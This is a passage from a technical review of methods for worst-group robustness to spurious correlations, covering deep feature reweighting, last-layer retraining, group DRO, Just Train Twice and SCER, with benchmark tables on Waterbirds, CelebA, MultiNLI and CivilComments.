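2. Discard the last layer and freeze the feature extractor.
3. Compute the final vector for every example in a held-out set with group labels, and rescale each entry to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
4. Keep every example of the smallest group, and draw a random sample of the same size from each other group.
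5. Fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to this balanced sample.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with ten random samples and average the weights.

The feature extractor is trained on unbalanced data because it needs many examples, and a balanced subset of the Waterbirds training set would contain only 4 × 56 = 224 images. Rescaling keeps the penalty from favouring entries with a large variance.

Step 4 discards examples instead of giving the minority more weight in the loss. According to Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) in *Thumb on the Scale*, loss weighting is optimal when data are plentiful relative to the number of parameters, and ineffective when an overparameterised model can separate the classes. Last-layer retraining falls between these cases, but on Waterbirds it is close to the second, with about 500 balanced images for 2,048 features.

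So few images also make it easy to fit noise, which is the reason for the L1 penalty. For two classes, with z the rescaled vector, the regression solves

$$\min_{w,b}\ \|w\|_1 + C\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i(w^\top z_i+b)}\right)$$

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. This penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. When all weights are zero, giving weight to an entry pays off only if its correlation with the label exceeds 2/(nC). With 500 examples and C = 0.01, that threshold is 0.4. If the 2,048 entries were independent and unrelated to the label, the largest chance correlation among them would be around 0.16, so a strong penalty would exclude them all. Without the penalty, WGA was 87.7% on Waterbirds and 86.0% on CelebA, compared with 92.9% and 88.3% with it.

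C is the only hyper-parameter that DFR tunes. The researchers fit the regression on half of the validation set with each of seven values of C between 0.01 and 1. They then choose the value that gives the highest worst-group accuracy on the other half and refit on the whole validation set.

Averaging makes use of some of the data that each balanced sample leaves out. Because the last layer is linear, averaging the ten classifiers' weights is the same as averaging their scores. On CelebA, a single fit had a WGA of 85%, and averaging three fits raised it to 88.6%. Further fits added little.

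### The benchmark results of 2022

Kirichenko and colleagues compared DFR with other methods on four benchmarks, using a pretrained ResNet-50 for images and a pretrained BERT for text. The balanced-subset method trains the whole network on groups of equal size. Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA) uses a validation set with group labels to infer those of the training data. Each dataset's row gives WGA, then average accuracy, in percent.

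| | ERM | Balanced subset | SSA | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group labels used | None | Training set; validation set for tuning | Validation set, for training and tuning | Training set; validation set for tuning | Validation set, for fitting and tuning |
| Waterbirds | 74.9 / 98.1 | 89.1 / – | 89.0 / 92.2 | 91.4 / 93.5 | 92.9 / 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 / 95.3 | 85.6 / – | 89.8 / 92.8 | 88.9 / 92.9 | 88.3 / 91.3 |
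| MultiNLI | 65.9 / 82.8 | 68.9 / – | 76.6 / 79.9 | 77.7 / 81.4 | 74.7 / 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 / 92.1 | – | 69.9 / 88.2 | 69.9 / 88.9 | 70.1 / 87.2 |

DFR raised worst-group accuracy by 18 points on Waterbirds, 41 on CelebA, 9 on MultiNLI and 15 on CivilComments. On three of the datasets it either beat group DRO or came within 1.5 points of it, and on MultiNLI it was 3 points behind. Its small lead on Waterbirds means little because group DRO's score differs between studies, and Deng and colleagues measured only 86.7% in their own runs.

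DFR also learns from different data than group DRO does. It needs no group labels for the training set, but it fits weights to validation examples that group DRO uses only for tuning. This gives DFR an advantage on Waterbirds, because a balanced sample of about 500 validation images contains about 125 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. SSA is a closer comparison because it uses the same labels as DFR. DFR was 3.9 points ahead of SSA on Waterbirds and level on CivilComments, but 1.5 points behind on CelebA and 1.9 on MultiNLI.

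The gain in WGA has a cost in average accuracy, which fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds. On new data with the same mixture of groups as the training set, DFR would make about three times as many errors as ERM. The extra errors must be on majority images, which make up 95% of that mixture. There the background is useful evidence, and the new last layer largely ignores it. Average accuracy fell by 4.0 points on CelebA and 4.9 on CivilComments, but by only 0.7 on MultiNLI. (For CelebA, an ablation in the appendix gives DFR an average of 89.6% instead of 91.3%, with the same WGA.)

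### Why reused training data works less well

A developer with group labels for the training set could draw the balanced sample from that set instead of collecting new data. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this in their appendix. They also trained feature extractors on data without the minority groups (on CelebA, without the blond men) and then used the removed examples to fit the last layer. The table gives WGA in percent.

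| Data for the feature extractor | Data for the new last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All training data | Original layer kept | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| All training data | Balanced training subset | 90.2 | 80.7 | 71.5 | 58.0 |
| All training data | Balanced validation subset | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| Without minority groups | Original layer kept | 31.9 | 21.7 | 66.0 | 8.4 |
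| Without minority groups | Balanced training subset | 89.9 | 89.0 | 73.0 | 66.5 |

The researchers attribute this to a shift in the feature vectors. The network has already fitted the minority examples in its training set, partly by memorising them, so the vectors for these examples differ from those for new minority examples. A last layer fitted to the training vectors can rely on directions that don't help on new examples. When the researchers projected the Waterbirds vectors onto two directions, the minority groups in the validation and test sets overlapped, while those in the reused training set lay elsewhere.

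The last row is the most direct check, because it differs from the second row only in the feature extractor. Both last layers were fitted to balanced samples from the same training set. Withholding the minority examples from the feature extractor raised WGA by 8.3 points on CelebA, 1.5 on MultiNLI and 8.5 on CivilComments, even though it had less data to learn from. On Waterbirds, WGA was 0.3 points lower, which is within the noise, although the appendix describes this variant as better on every dataset. The advantage of validation data on Waterbirds may therefore come from its larger balanced sample, which has about 500 images rather than 224. Sample size can't explain the result on MultiNLI, where the smallest group has 613 examples in the validation set and 1,521 in the training set.

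The held-out data used for retraining must also have better group balance than the original training data. Hill and colleagues found in 2025 that last-layer retraining (LLR) did not improve on ERM when both sets had the same group balance, though they still describe DFR as the best-performing form of LLR.

### How much held-out data is needed

A balanced set of about 500 images was enough to retrain the last layer on Waterbirds, but Kirichenko and colleagues did not vary this number on the benchmarks, so the minimum is unknown. The smallest group limits the size of a balanced set. MultiNLI's validation set has 82,462 sentence pairs, but the smallest of its six groups has only 613, so a balanced set has at most 6 × 613 = 3,678 pairs.

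A developer would have to collect more data than the Waterbirds figure suggests, because the Waterbirds validation set has an unusually high share of minority images. In data with the same mix of groups as the training set, finding 125 waterbirds on land would take about 10,700 labelled images, more than twice the size of the training set. A developer who can find or construct minority examples directly avoids most of this labelling.

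With so little data, it helps to refit only a few parameters. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted different parts of the network on the balanced validation data:

| Part refitted from scratch | Waterbirds WGA | CelebA WGA |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.1% | 88.3% |
| Last two layers | 93.1% | 87.2% |
| Last block of layers | 90.7% | 83.0% |
| Whole network | 35.6% | 77.8% |

The bottom row is an unfair comparison on its own, because the network starts from random weights. A pretrained ResNet-50 fine-tuned only on the balanced validation set also scored below DFR, at 89.3% and 84.4%, so the large unbalanced training set still contributes useful features.

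The WGA of the original network is a poor predictor of its WGA after DFR. Across eight training configurations on Waterbirds, WGA ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before retraining and from 88.0% to 93.1% afterwards. The network that started at 24.1% reached 88.0%, close to the 89.5% reached by the network that started at 76.5%. A developer who chooses a feature extractor by its original WGA may therefore reject a good one.

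### Earlier uses of the same idea

Researchers had already retrained classifiers on frozen features to address a different problem, class imbalance, in which some classes have far fewer examples than others. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, used a version of ImageNet whose 1,000 classes have between 5 and 1,280 training images. Ordinary training reached 44.4% accuracy on a balanced test set. They then froze everything but the last layer and refitted that layer for ten epochs, drawing every class equally often. This method, which they call classifier retraining (cRT), raised accuracy to 49.5%. Accuracy rose from 7.7% to 27.0% on classes with fewer than 20 images, but fell from 65.9% to 61.5% on those with more than 100.

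Updating the other layers too in this second stage gave worse results. Fine-tuning the whole network reached 46.3%, or 48.8% with a smaller learning rate. The frozen features worked best when the first stage sampled the data in its natural proportions. Kang and colleagues concluded that class imbalance may greatly harm the classifier while doing little harm to the representation.

They also observed that common classes had larger last-layer weights, which biases predictions towards those classes. One of their simpler remedies, learnable weight scaling (LWS), therefore refits a single scaling factor per class. More recent work still uses the two-stage approach. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) reports that balanced retraining improves accuracy on rare classes even when the first stage already uses a loss that corrects for class frequency.

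But balancing the classes does not balance the groups. Kirichenko and colleagues applied both methods, and several intermediate versions, to data with spurious features.

| Parameters refitted | Data | How the data are balanced | Waterbirds WGA | CelebA WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor per class (LWS) | Training | Classes sampled equally | 40.0% | 35.6% |
| Last layer (cRT) | Training | Classes sampled equally | 74.5% | 52.9% |
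| Last layer | Training | Groups sampled equally | 76.5% | 56.1% |
| Last layer | Validation | Groups sampled equally | 89.2% | 67.7% |
| Last layer, as in DFR | Training | Groups cut to equal size | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| Last layer (DFR) | Validation | Groups cut to equal size | 92.9% | 88.3% |

LWS cannot repair the toy classifier because multiplying both weights by the same factor leaves their ratio unchanged. The methods in the next three rows use all the available data but draw each class or group equally often, so they repeat the same few minority examples many times. On CelebA, switching from equal sampling to equal group sizes coincides with a gain of 20.6 points on validation data. Not all of this gain comes from the subsampling, because DFR also adds the L1 penalty and the averaging. But those two steps improved CelebA by only two or three points each in their own ablations, so most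 of the gain comes from the subsampling or from differences in the fitting procedure. The gap is smaller on Waterbirds, as expected, because its validation set is already fairly balanced.

Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2020), in *Overparameterisation and worst-case generalisation*, had already applied classifier retraining to the problem of spurious features. They trained a network with ERM, froze its features and refitted the classifier after subsampling the dominant groups. Their second remedy keeps the original classifier but adjusts its decision threshold according to the spurious feature. In the toy example, the score is c + 3s, so with a threshold of 3 on water and −3 on land, the decision depends only on c. This needs no retraining, but it requires knowing the background of each new image.

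Menon and colleagues found both corrections competitive with changes to the training itself. They also found that larger models could improve worst-group error after correction, whereas Sagawa and colleagues had found that larger models made it worse. The two results are compatible if the increase in error with model size comes mainly from the last layer. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, Menon and colleagues reused training data for the retraining, and they present using held-out data as one of their improvements.

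Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, reached a similar conclusion at about the same time for domain generalisation. In that setting, a classifier trained on several kinds of data must work on an unseen kind, such as a new style of image. They trained a ResNet-50 with ERM on the training domains, froze it and fitted a linear classifier to data from all domains, including the test domain. They call this "cheating" because the test domain is supposed to be unavailable, but they scored the classifier on images that were not used to fit it.

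Accuracy rose by around 10 to 15 points over the best existing methods. Training the whole network on all domains rarely did much better, though it was about 5 points ahead on a few domains. The same linear classifier did not reliably perform well on features from a network that was only pretrained, so the first stage of training had helped. Rosenfeld and colleagues infer that a small amount of data from the new domain would be enough to refit the last layer. Their experiment is weaker evidence for that, since they trained the classifier on data from every domain. It mainly shows that the problem is in the last layer, and leaves open how to fit that layer without data from the new domain.

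### Backgrounds in ImageNet

Besides the four benchmarks, which have known groups, Kirichenko and colleagues tried to change what ImageNet networks rely on in ordinary photographs. ImageNet-9 is a subset with nine broad classes and about 45,000 training images. In another version, Mixed-Rand, each object is pasted onto a random background. This removes the correlation between object and background without group labels, but it requires cutting out the objects.

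The researchers froze an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and fitted a new last layer for the nine classes. A layer fitted to the original photographs correctly classified 92% of objects on black backgrounds but only 86% on random ones. The features for recognising the objects were evidently present, and the random backgrounds caused the additional errors. Fitting the layer to Mixed-Rand images, which have random backgrounds, raised accuracy on both tests and on objects pasted onto paintings. Fitting it to a mixture of original and Mixed-Rand images kept most of the accuracy on ordinary photographs. The small loss on those photographs is unavoidable to the extent that the background helps predict the class.

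In a further test, they replaced the background of each image with seven alternatives. The prediction stayed the same in 87.5% of cases with the layer fitted to original photographs, 92.4% with the one fitted to Mixed-Rand and 93.1% with the one fitted to the mixture. Retraining prevented about two fifths of the changes in prediction. It helped much less on ImageNet-R, which differs from ImageNet in more than its backgrounds. The gain there was small even with all 45,000 images. Retraining the last layer of a vision transformer, another type of image network, gave similar results on unusual backgrounds but no improvement on ImageNet-R.

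### Texture and the limits of reweighting

Texture is a harder case. When an image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, networks trained on ImageNet usually classify it by texture, while people usually classify it by shape. A network's shape bias is the share of these images that it classifies by shape. Stylised ImageNet is a copy of ImageNet in which style transfer has removed the original textures, so a network trained on it has to rely more on shape. The table compares training a whole ResNet-50 with refitting only the last layer of one trained on ordinary ImageNet. ImageNet-C consists of corrupted images.

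| What is trained | Training images | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | Ordinary | 21.4% | 76.0% | 39.8% |
| Whole network | Stylised | 81.4% | 60.3% | 38.1% |
| Whole network | Both | 34.7% | 74.6% | 45.7% |
| Last layer only | Stylised | 34.0% | 65.1% | 36.7% |
| Last layer only | Both | 30.6% | 74.5% | 40.7% |

Refitting the last layer on stylised images raises the shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, about a fifth of the way to the 81.4% that full training on the same images reaches. ImageNet accuracy falls from 76.0% to 65.1%, and accuracy on corrupted images also falls. When both methods use both stylised and ordinary images, refitting comes closer to full training in shape bias and matches its ImageNet accuracy, but it raises accuracy on corrupted images by only 0.9 points, compared with 5.9 for full training. Refitting takes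 minutes on a single GPU once the feature vectors have been computed. For a vision transformer, it raised the shape bias from 36% to 39.9% without lowering ImageNet accuracy.

Shape bias measures how a classifier uses its features, not how well it represents them. Another ResNet-50, trained on both kinds of image and then fine-tuned on ordinary ones, has a shape bias of only 20.5%, yet it is more accurate than the standard network on all three accuracy tests. In earlier work, its features also transferred better to a task that requires outlining objects. Kirichenko and colleagues take this as a sign that its last layer weights texture heavily even though its shape features are good.

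But weighting does not account for the whole gap between 34.0% and 81.4%. A new last layer can only combine what the frozen vector already contains, while full training on stylised images can build features that a network trained on ordinary photographs lacks or encodes only nonlinearly. Some of the gap may also arise because the frozen layers were not trained on stylised images and may process them badly. ImageNet accuracy falls because texture helps to identify objects in ordinary photographs, so a classifier that gives it less weight loses useful evidence as well as a source of error.

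## Do robust training methods learn better features, or only a better last layer?

DFR repairs a classifier after training. Other methods change the training itself, which alters both the feature extractor and the last layer, so a higher WGA doesn't show which of the two improved. One test is to retrain the last layer on each method's features using the same procedure. A method's advantage should remain if it learned better features, but disappear if it only weighted the features better.

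### Group DRO

Group DRO replaces the average loss with the mean loss of the worst group:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta)$$

Networks train on small batches, and the worst group can change from one batch to the next. An earlier algorithm trained on whichever group was currently worst, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. They instead give each group a weight q_g, with all weights adding up to one, and solve

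$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$$

The two problems have the same solution, because the maximum over q puts all the weight on the group with the largest loss. Each training step first updates the weights and then moves θ to lower the weighted loss:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta L_h}}$$

Here η is the step size. Suppose the loss is 2 for waterbirds on land, 1 for landbirds on water and 0.05 for each majority group. If the weights start equal and η = 0.01, then after 100 steps at these losses waterbirds on land have 61% of the weight, landbirds on water 22% and each majority group 9%. As the worst group's loss falls, its weight stops growing relative to the others. A pass through the data takes less than 5% longer than with ordinary training.

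Group DRO often gains little with standard settings. A large network trained by ERM fits every training example, so its loss is close to zero in every group, which nearly solves the group DRO problem already. Sagawa and colleagues therefore prevented a perfect fit, either by stopping training early or by raising the penalty on squared weights from 0.0001 to 1 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The table gives test WGA for ERM and then for group DRO.

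| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0% / 76.9% | 41.1% / 41.1% | 65.7% / 66.4% |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3% / 84.6% | 37.8% / 86.7% | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7% / 86.0% | 25.0% / 88.3% | 66.0% / 77.7% |

When a network cannot fit all its training data, the training objective determines which examples it gets wrong. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, ERM correctly classified 35.7% of the worst group's training images, while group DRO reached 97.5%.

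The smallest groups still had the largest gap between training and test accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss before taking the maximum over groups, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. At C = 2, the best value on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 to the loss for waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss for landbirds on land, so training pushes the smaller group's loss further down. WGA rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

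### Reweighting and subsampling

A simpler approach fixes the weights in advance. Idrissi and colleagues (2022) argued that balancing the data by class or by group is a competitive baseline. Reweighting gives examples from small classes or groups more weight in the loss, or samples them more often. Subsampling discards examples until all classes or groups are the same size.

Balancing the classes requires no group labels, but it doesn't always weaken the spurious correlation. In Waterbirds, 5% of each kind of bird has the unusual background, so the correlation strength remains 95% after the classes are weighted equally. CelebA is different because blond people are rare and blond men much rarer. Class balancing raises the share of blond people among the men from 2% to 11%, which makes a classifier more likely to label a man blond.

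Balancing the groups breaks the correlation. However, drawing each Waterbirds group equally often means that each image of a waterbird on land appears about 21 times per pass through the data, while each image of a landbird on land appears only about once in three passes. This repetition makes the rare images easy to memorise. Subsampling avoids the repetition but leaves only 224 images.

Sagawa and colleagues prove that for convex losses, some set of fixed weights gives the same solution as group DRO. They also construct a counterexample for the non-convex case, which includes neural networks. In this example, with two data points and one parameter, the group DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights leads to a worst-case loss of 1. Even where suitable weights exist, finding them requires solving the group DRO problem, and weights inversely proportional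 to group size are only a guess.

Group reweighting works well on two of the three datasets that Sagawa and colleagues tested. With the weight penalty and number of epochs tuned for each method, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. On MultiNLI it scored 64.8%, below both ERM (66.4%) and group DRO (77.7%). Sagawa and colleagues suspect that the fixed weights overemphasised the rarest group in MultiNLI.

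### Just Train Twice

Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2021, needs no group labels for the training set. It first trains a model by ERM for a limited time and collects the training examples that the model gets wrong. It then trains a second model on all the data, with more weight on those examples. JTT still needs a validation set with group labels to tune how long the first model trains and how much extra weight the examples get.

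The method relies on the first model's errors being mostly minority examples. If that model used only the background on Waterbirds, it would misclassify exactly the 240 minority images. Giving these images 19 times the normal weight would make them count about as much as the 4,555 majority images, which would remove the correlation between background and bird type.

Suppose instead that the first model has partly learned both features, and misclassifies 60% of the minority images and 5% of the majority images. It then selects 144 minority images and 228 majority images. With the same factor of 19, the weighted correlation strength is still 75%, and much of the additional weight goes to majority images that are hard for some other reason.

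Qiu and colleagues tested this assumption on their Boolean data and on Dominoes. They compared the set A of selected examples with the set B of true minority examples, using the Jaccard score

$$\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0.31 in the example above. When the spurious feature was a parity function much simpler than the core feature, the network learned it in an early burst, and JTT and a related method, SPARE, identified the minority successfully. With staircase functions and the harder Dominoes images, the network learned both features at the same time. The Jaccard score then stayed below 0.5 at every stopping time, and giving the selected examples more weight did not improve WGA.

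Qiu and colleagues conclude that the usual benchmarks favour such methods because the benchmarks' spurious features are much easier to learn than the core features. Their evidence of failure comes from constructed datasets, so it shows that the assumption can be wrong but not how often it is wrong in practice. Even on the usual benchmarks, the gains can be small. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reproduces results from an earlier comparison in which JTT had a WGA of 72.0% on Waterbirds, against 69.1% for ERM.

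### The same last layer for every method

Izmailov and colleagues asked whether gains in WGA come from the features. They trained networks with ERM, class reweighting, group reweighting and group DRO, then applied the same DFR step to all of them. They tuned only group DRO for WGA, using the validation set, which gave it an advantage.

On Waterbirds, DFR raised the WGA of ERM from 68.8% to 91.1%, while that of early-stopped group DRO went from 90.6% to 90%. The table gives WGA in percent before and after DFR on five datasets. Its values come from the detailed results in the appendix and differ from the figures above by up to 0.1 percentage points. CivilComments has four groups here.

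| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | WILDS-FMOW | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.9 → 91.1 | 44.0 → 89.4 | 31.4 → 41.6 | 67.5 → 72.6 | 61.0 → 78.8 |
| Class reweighting | 65.4 → 90.4 | 46.1 → 88.3 | 30.5 → 40.9 | 68.0 → 72.2 | 63.4 → 78.5 |
| Class reweighting, stopped early | 74.5 → 89.1 | 76.8 → 89.6 | – | – | 78.9 → 76.9 |
| Group reweighting | 67.7 → 91.3 | 49.1 → 85.4 | 31.2 → 41.1 | 62.0 → 71.6 | 73.5 → 79.3 |
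| Group reweighting, stopped early | 77.4 → 90.7 | 83.7 → 89.8 | – | – | 74.7 → 77.0 |
| Group DRO | 68.5 → 88.2 | 66.3 → 90.4 | 30.2 → 40.3 | 70.1 → 71.8 | 70.6 → 80.2 |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 90.7 → 89.9 | 90.6 → 91.1 | 33.1 → 42.5 | 73.5 → 73.3 | 80.4 → 77.3 |

After DFR, no method is more than 1.7 points ahead of ERM on any of these datasets. On CelebA, early-stopped group DRO leads ERM by 46.6 points before DFR and by 1.7 after. CXR-14, a chest X-ray dataset, has no group labels for training, so only class reweighting could be compared with ERM there. Class reweighting leads ERM in worst-group AUC by 0.025 before DFR and by 0.009 after.

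DFR also leaves the performance of the best group DRO runs almost unchanged on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, so group DRO's own last layer already uses its features about as well as one retrained with DFR. ERM's features perform nearly as well with a suitable last layer. These results support Izmailov and colleagues' interpretation that group DRO mainly improves the last layer.

FMOW is an exception, because DFR raises even early-stopped group DRO from 33.1% to 42.5%. The validation and test images are both more recent than the training images, so a last layer fitted to validation images adapts to the later period as well as to the balance of regions. Every method in the table gains between 9 and 11 points, which is consistent with a cause that has little to do with how the network was trained. Group DRO's gain should therefore not count as evidence that it weights the regions badly.

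On CivilComments, DFR lowers the WGA of early-stopped group DRO from 80.4% to 77.3%. The features can support at least 80.4%, since the original last layer reached it, so the score after DFR understates their quality. A fairer comparison uses the better of each method's two last layers. ERM then scores 78.8% and early-stopped group DRO 80.4%, still a difference of less than two points.

The results on MultiNLI are less certain. Group DRO reached 73.5% in this comparison, but Sagawa and colleagues had reported 77.7% with the same kind of model. ERM followed by DFR scored 72.6% here and 74.7% in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, three to five points below the stronger group DRO result. The small difference in the table may therefore partly reflect a weak run of group DRO.

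### Early stopping, weight decay and data augmentation

Izmailov and colleagues used the same test to separate the effects of regularisation on the features from its effects on the last layer. Early stopping greatly improves several methods before DFR but generally makes little difference after it. On CelebA, for example, early stopping raises group DRO's WGA from 66.3% to 90.6% before DFR, but only from 90.4% to 91.1% after DFR. Late in training, the last layer apparently puts more weight on the spurious feature, while the core feature remains decodable. Five epochs of ERM were enough to reach nearly the best WGA after DFR on every dataset, and longer training did not reduce it.

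Group reweighting on CelebA is an exception to this pattern. Its WGA after DFR is 85.4% without early stopping and 89.8% with it, a gap well beyond the variation between runs. Repeating the same 1,387 images of blond men many times may have damaged the features, though the experiment does not test this explanation. Group DRO on Waterbirds also lost some decodability in long runs, but its WGA before DFR fell more.

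Weight decay, the penalty on squared weights, had a similar effect. On CelebA, ERM without weight decay had the lowest WGA of all the settings, about five points below the best, but the highest after DFR. The penalty had made the last layer rely less on gender without improving the features. FMOW was the only dataset where some weight decay helped the features. These results suggest that group DRO needs strong regularisation to keep the last layer from fitting the training data in a way that fails on new minority examples. However, the ERM experiments stopped at a coefficient of 0.01, far below the value of 1 that Sagawa and colleagues used on Waterbirds.

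Data augmentation, which alters the training images at random, can change the features themselves. Izmailov and colleagues compared five settings:

- no augmentation
- random crops and horizontal flips
- MixUp, which blends pairs of images and their labels
- random erasing, which covers a rectangular block of the image
- AugMix, which combines several altered versions of an image

AugMix gave the best WGA after DFR on each dataset, but training without augmentation was competitive everywhere except on CXR-14. MixUp helped on Waterbirds and CelebA, but on FMOW it lowered WGA after DFR from 42% without augmentation to 30%. Izmailov and colleagues suspect that blending such detailed satellite images makes the task too hard. This 12-point loss remains after the last layer is refitted, so the DFR test can detect differences in features, and the similar scores of ERM and group DRO don't simply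 reflect an insensitive test.

Random erasing hurt the features on Waterbirds. The proposed reason is that an erased block can easily hide a small bird but rarely hides the whole background, which encourages the network to use the background. The direct evidence for this is weak, because the WGA for decoding the background was 91.8% with random erasing and 91.4% without augmentation, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

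### Methods aimed at the representation

The choice of base model and pretraining changed the features much more than the training method did. Izmailov and colleagues therefore left open whether any training method can give clearly better features than ERM for the same base model. They suggested testing ensembles of networks, the remedy for gradient starvation, and methods that increase feature diversity.

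Several methods are designed to improve the representation directly. Correct-n-Contrast, from Zhang and colleagues (2021), identifies likely minority examples and uses a contrastive loss, which pulls the feature vectors of some pairs of examples together and pushes those of others apart. Rich feature construction, from Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), is meant to build a more diverse set of features before training the final classifier. Feature-augmented training, from Chen and colleagues (2023), adds new features in rounds while retaining the ones already learned. Izmailov and colleagues include none of the three in their comparison, though they name rich feature construction as a candidate for future tests. Their results therefore don't show whether the features from these methods would still beat ERM's after the same DFR step.

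Ye and colleagues compared their method, Freeze then Train, with ERM, and retrained the last layer in the same way for both. The method's gains under label noise therefore reflect better features than ERM's, mainly because it preserves pretrained features.

Park and colleagues propose a more direct intervention, Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization (SCER). It requires group labels for the training data. SCER computes the mean feature vector of each group and derives two directions from these means. The spurious direction Δ_s is the average difference between groups with the same label but different backgrounds, and the core direction Δ_c is the average difference between groups with the same background but different labels. For a last layer with weights β, SCER adds two terms to the group DRO loss:

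$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DRO}} + \lambda_s \frac{\beta^\top \Delta_s}{\|\beta\|_\Sigma} - \lambda_c \frac{\beta^\top \Delta_c}{\|\beta\|_\Sigma}, \qquad \|\beta\|_\Sigma = \sqrt{\beta^\top \Sigma \beta}$$

Σ is the covariance matrix of the feature vectors, and SCER averages the terms over the classes. The first term penalises the last layer for responding to the background, and the second rewards it for responding to the bird. Park and colleagues write each term as a correlation multiplied by a magnitude, but the magnitude cancels, which gives this simpler form.

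Their theorem motivates the two terms. It assumes that the feature vectors of each group follow a normal distribution with the same covariance, and that the minority groups are almost absent from training. If the classifier relies on the spurious feature, its worst-group error is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\beta^\top\Delta_s}{\|\beta\|_\Sigma}-\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\beta^\top\Delta_c}{\|\beta\|_\Sigma}\right)$$

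where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The link to the training loss is loose, because the theorem uses signed differences between group means, while the method as described takes the absolute value of each entry.

The formula also shows why a lower error does not imply better features. The table uses a vector with one core entry and one spurious entry, each with noise of variance 1. The gaps are the differences between the group means in these two entries.

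| Core gap | Spurious gap | Last-layer weights, core : spurious | WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1 : 2 | 9% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 : 0 | 84% |
| 2 | 0 | 1 : 0 | 84% |
| 3 | 4 | 1 : 0 | 93% |

The first row is the ERM solution under the assumptions of the theorem. Changing only the last layer raises WGA to 84%, as does removing the spurious feature from the vector. Both changes lower the SCER penalty. The last row is the only one with a better representation of the core feature, and the only one where WGA after DFR would exceed what ERM's features allow.

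Park and colleagues did not retrain the last layer on SCER's features, so they did not hold that step equal. They did repeat the set-up of Izmailov and colleagues on four datasets, which permits an indirect comparison of WGA:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments (4 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, then DFR | 91.1% | 89.4% | 72.6% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 90.7% | 90.6% | 73.5% | 80.4% |
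| SCER | 91.7% | 91.9% | 77.9% | 82.9% |

SCER's features must support at least the WGA that its own last layer achieves, so its leads of four to five points over ERM with DFR on the text datasets could reflect better features, but neither lead is conclusive. On CivilComments, DFR understated the quality of group DRO's features by three points and may do the same for ERM's. On MultiNLI, SCER's 77.9% is almost the same as the 77.7% that Sagawa and colleagues reported for group DRO in 2019.

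Park and colleagues also present two-dimensional projections of the Waterbirds vectors, in which images cluster by bird under SCER but mainly by background under ERM. This suggests that SCER changes the feature extractor. But a vector with less information about the background does not necessarily contain more about the bird, as the third row of the example shows.

Their experiments on coloured digits provide better evidence that robust training can improve features. The digit determines the label except for 25% random label noise, so a classifier that uses only the digit should reach about 75% accuracy. In one version, colour agrees with the noisy label 80% of the time, so the core feature is noisier than the spurious one. Ye and colleagues predict that ERM damages the representation under this condition. In this version, WGA was 67.3% for DFR, 73.1% for group DRO and 73.6% for SCER.

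DFR had a balanced validation set of 10,000 images, so a shortage of held-out data probably does not explain its lower score. The gap of about six points suggests that group DRO and SCER learned features that ERM did not. Group DRO achieves most of this advantage without SCER's additional terms. A poorly fitted last layer could also have lowered the DFR score, and applying the same DFR step to the group DRO and SCER features would test that.

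## How much of the core signal comes from pretraining, and does fine-tuning keep it?

When robust training methods all started from the same network, they differed little in how decodable they left the core feature. The choice of starting network matters more. Developers usually take a network already trained on a large general dataset (pretraining) and continue training all its weights on their own task (fine-tuning). The core feature that DFR recovers from the final vector can come from either stage, and fine-tuning can damage what pretraining supplied.

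### Accuracy as a guide to features

Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned 78 networks on Waterbirds, 78 on CelebA, 40 on FMOW and 40 on CXR-14, all with ERM. The networks differed in pretraining and in architecture, ranging from AlexNet and the ResNets to the 2022 convolutional network ConvNeXt and several vision transformers. For each network, the researchers compared average accuracy with WGA before and after DFR.

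Before DFR, average accuracy was an unreliable guide to WGA. Many of the Waterbirds networks had a WGA of about 20% regardless of their average accuracy. On CelebA, a ResNet-101 had the highest WGA, 51%, with an average accuracy of 95.45%, while a ConvNeXt XLarge had a higher average accuracy of 96.2% but a lower WGA. After DFR, WGA rose nearly linearly with average accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and FMOW, and the networks with the best average accuracy also had the best WGA. A developer can therefore use ordinary validation accuracy to choose a feature extractor for use with DFR.

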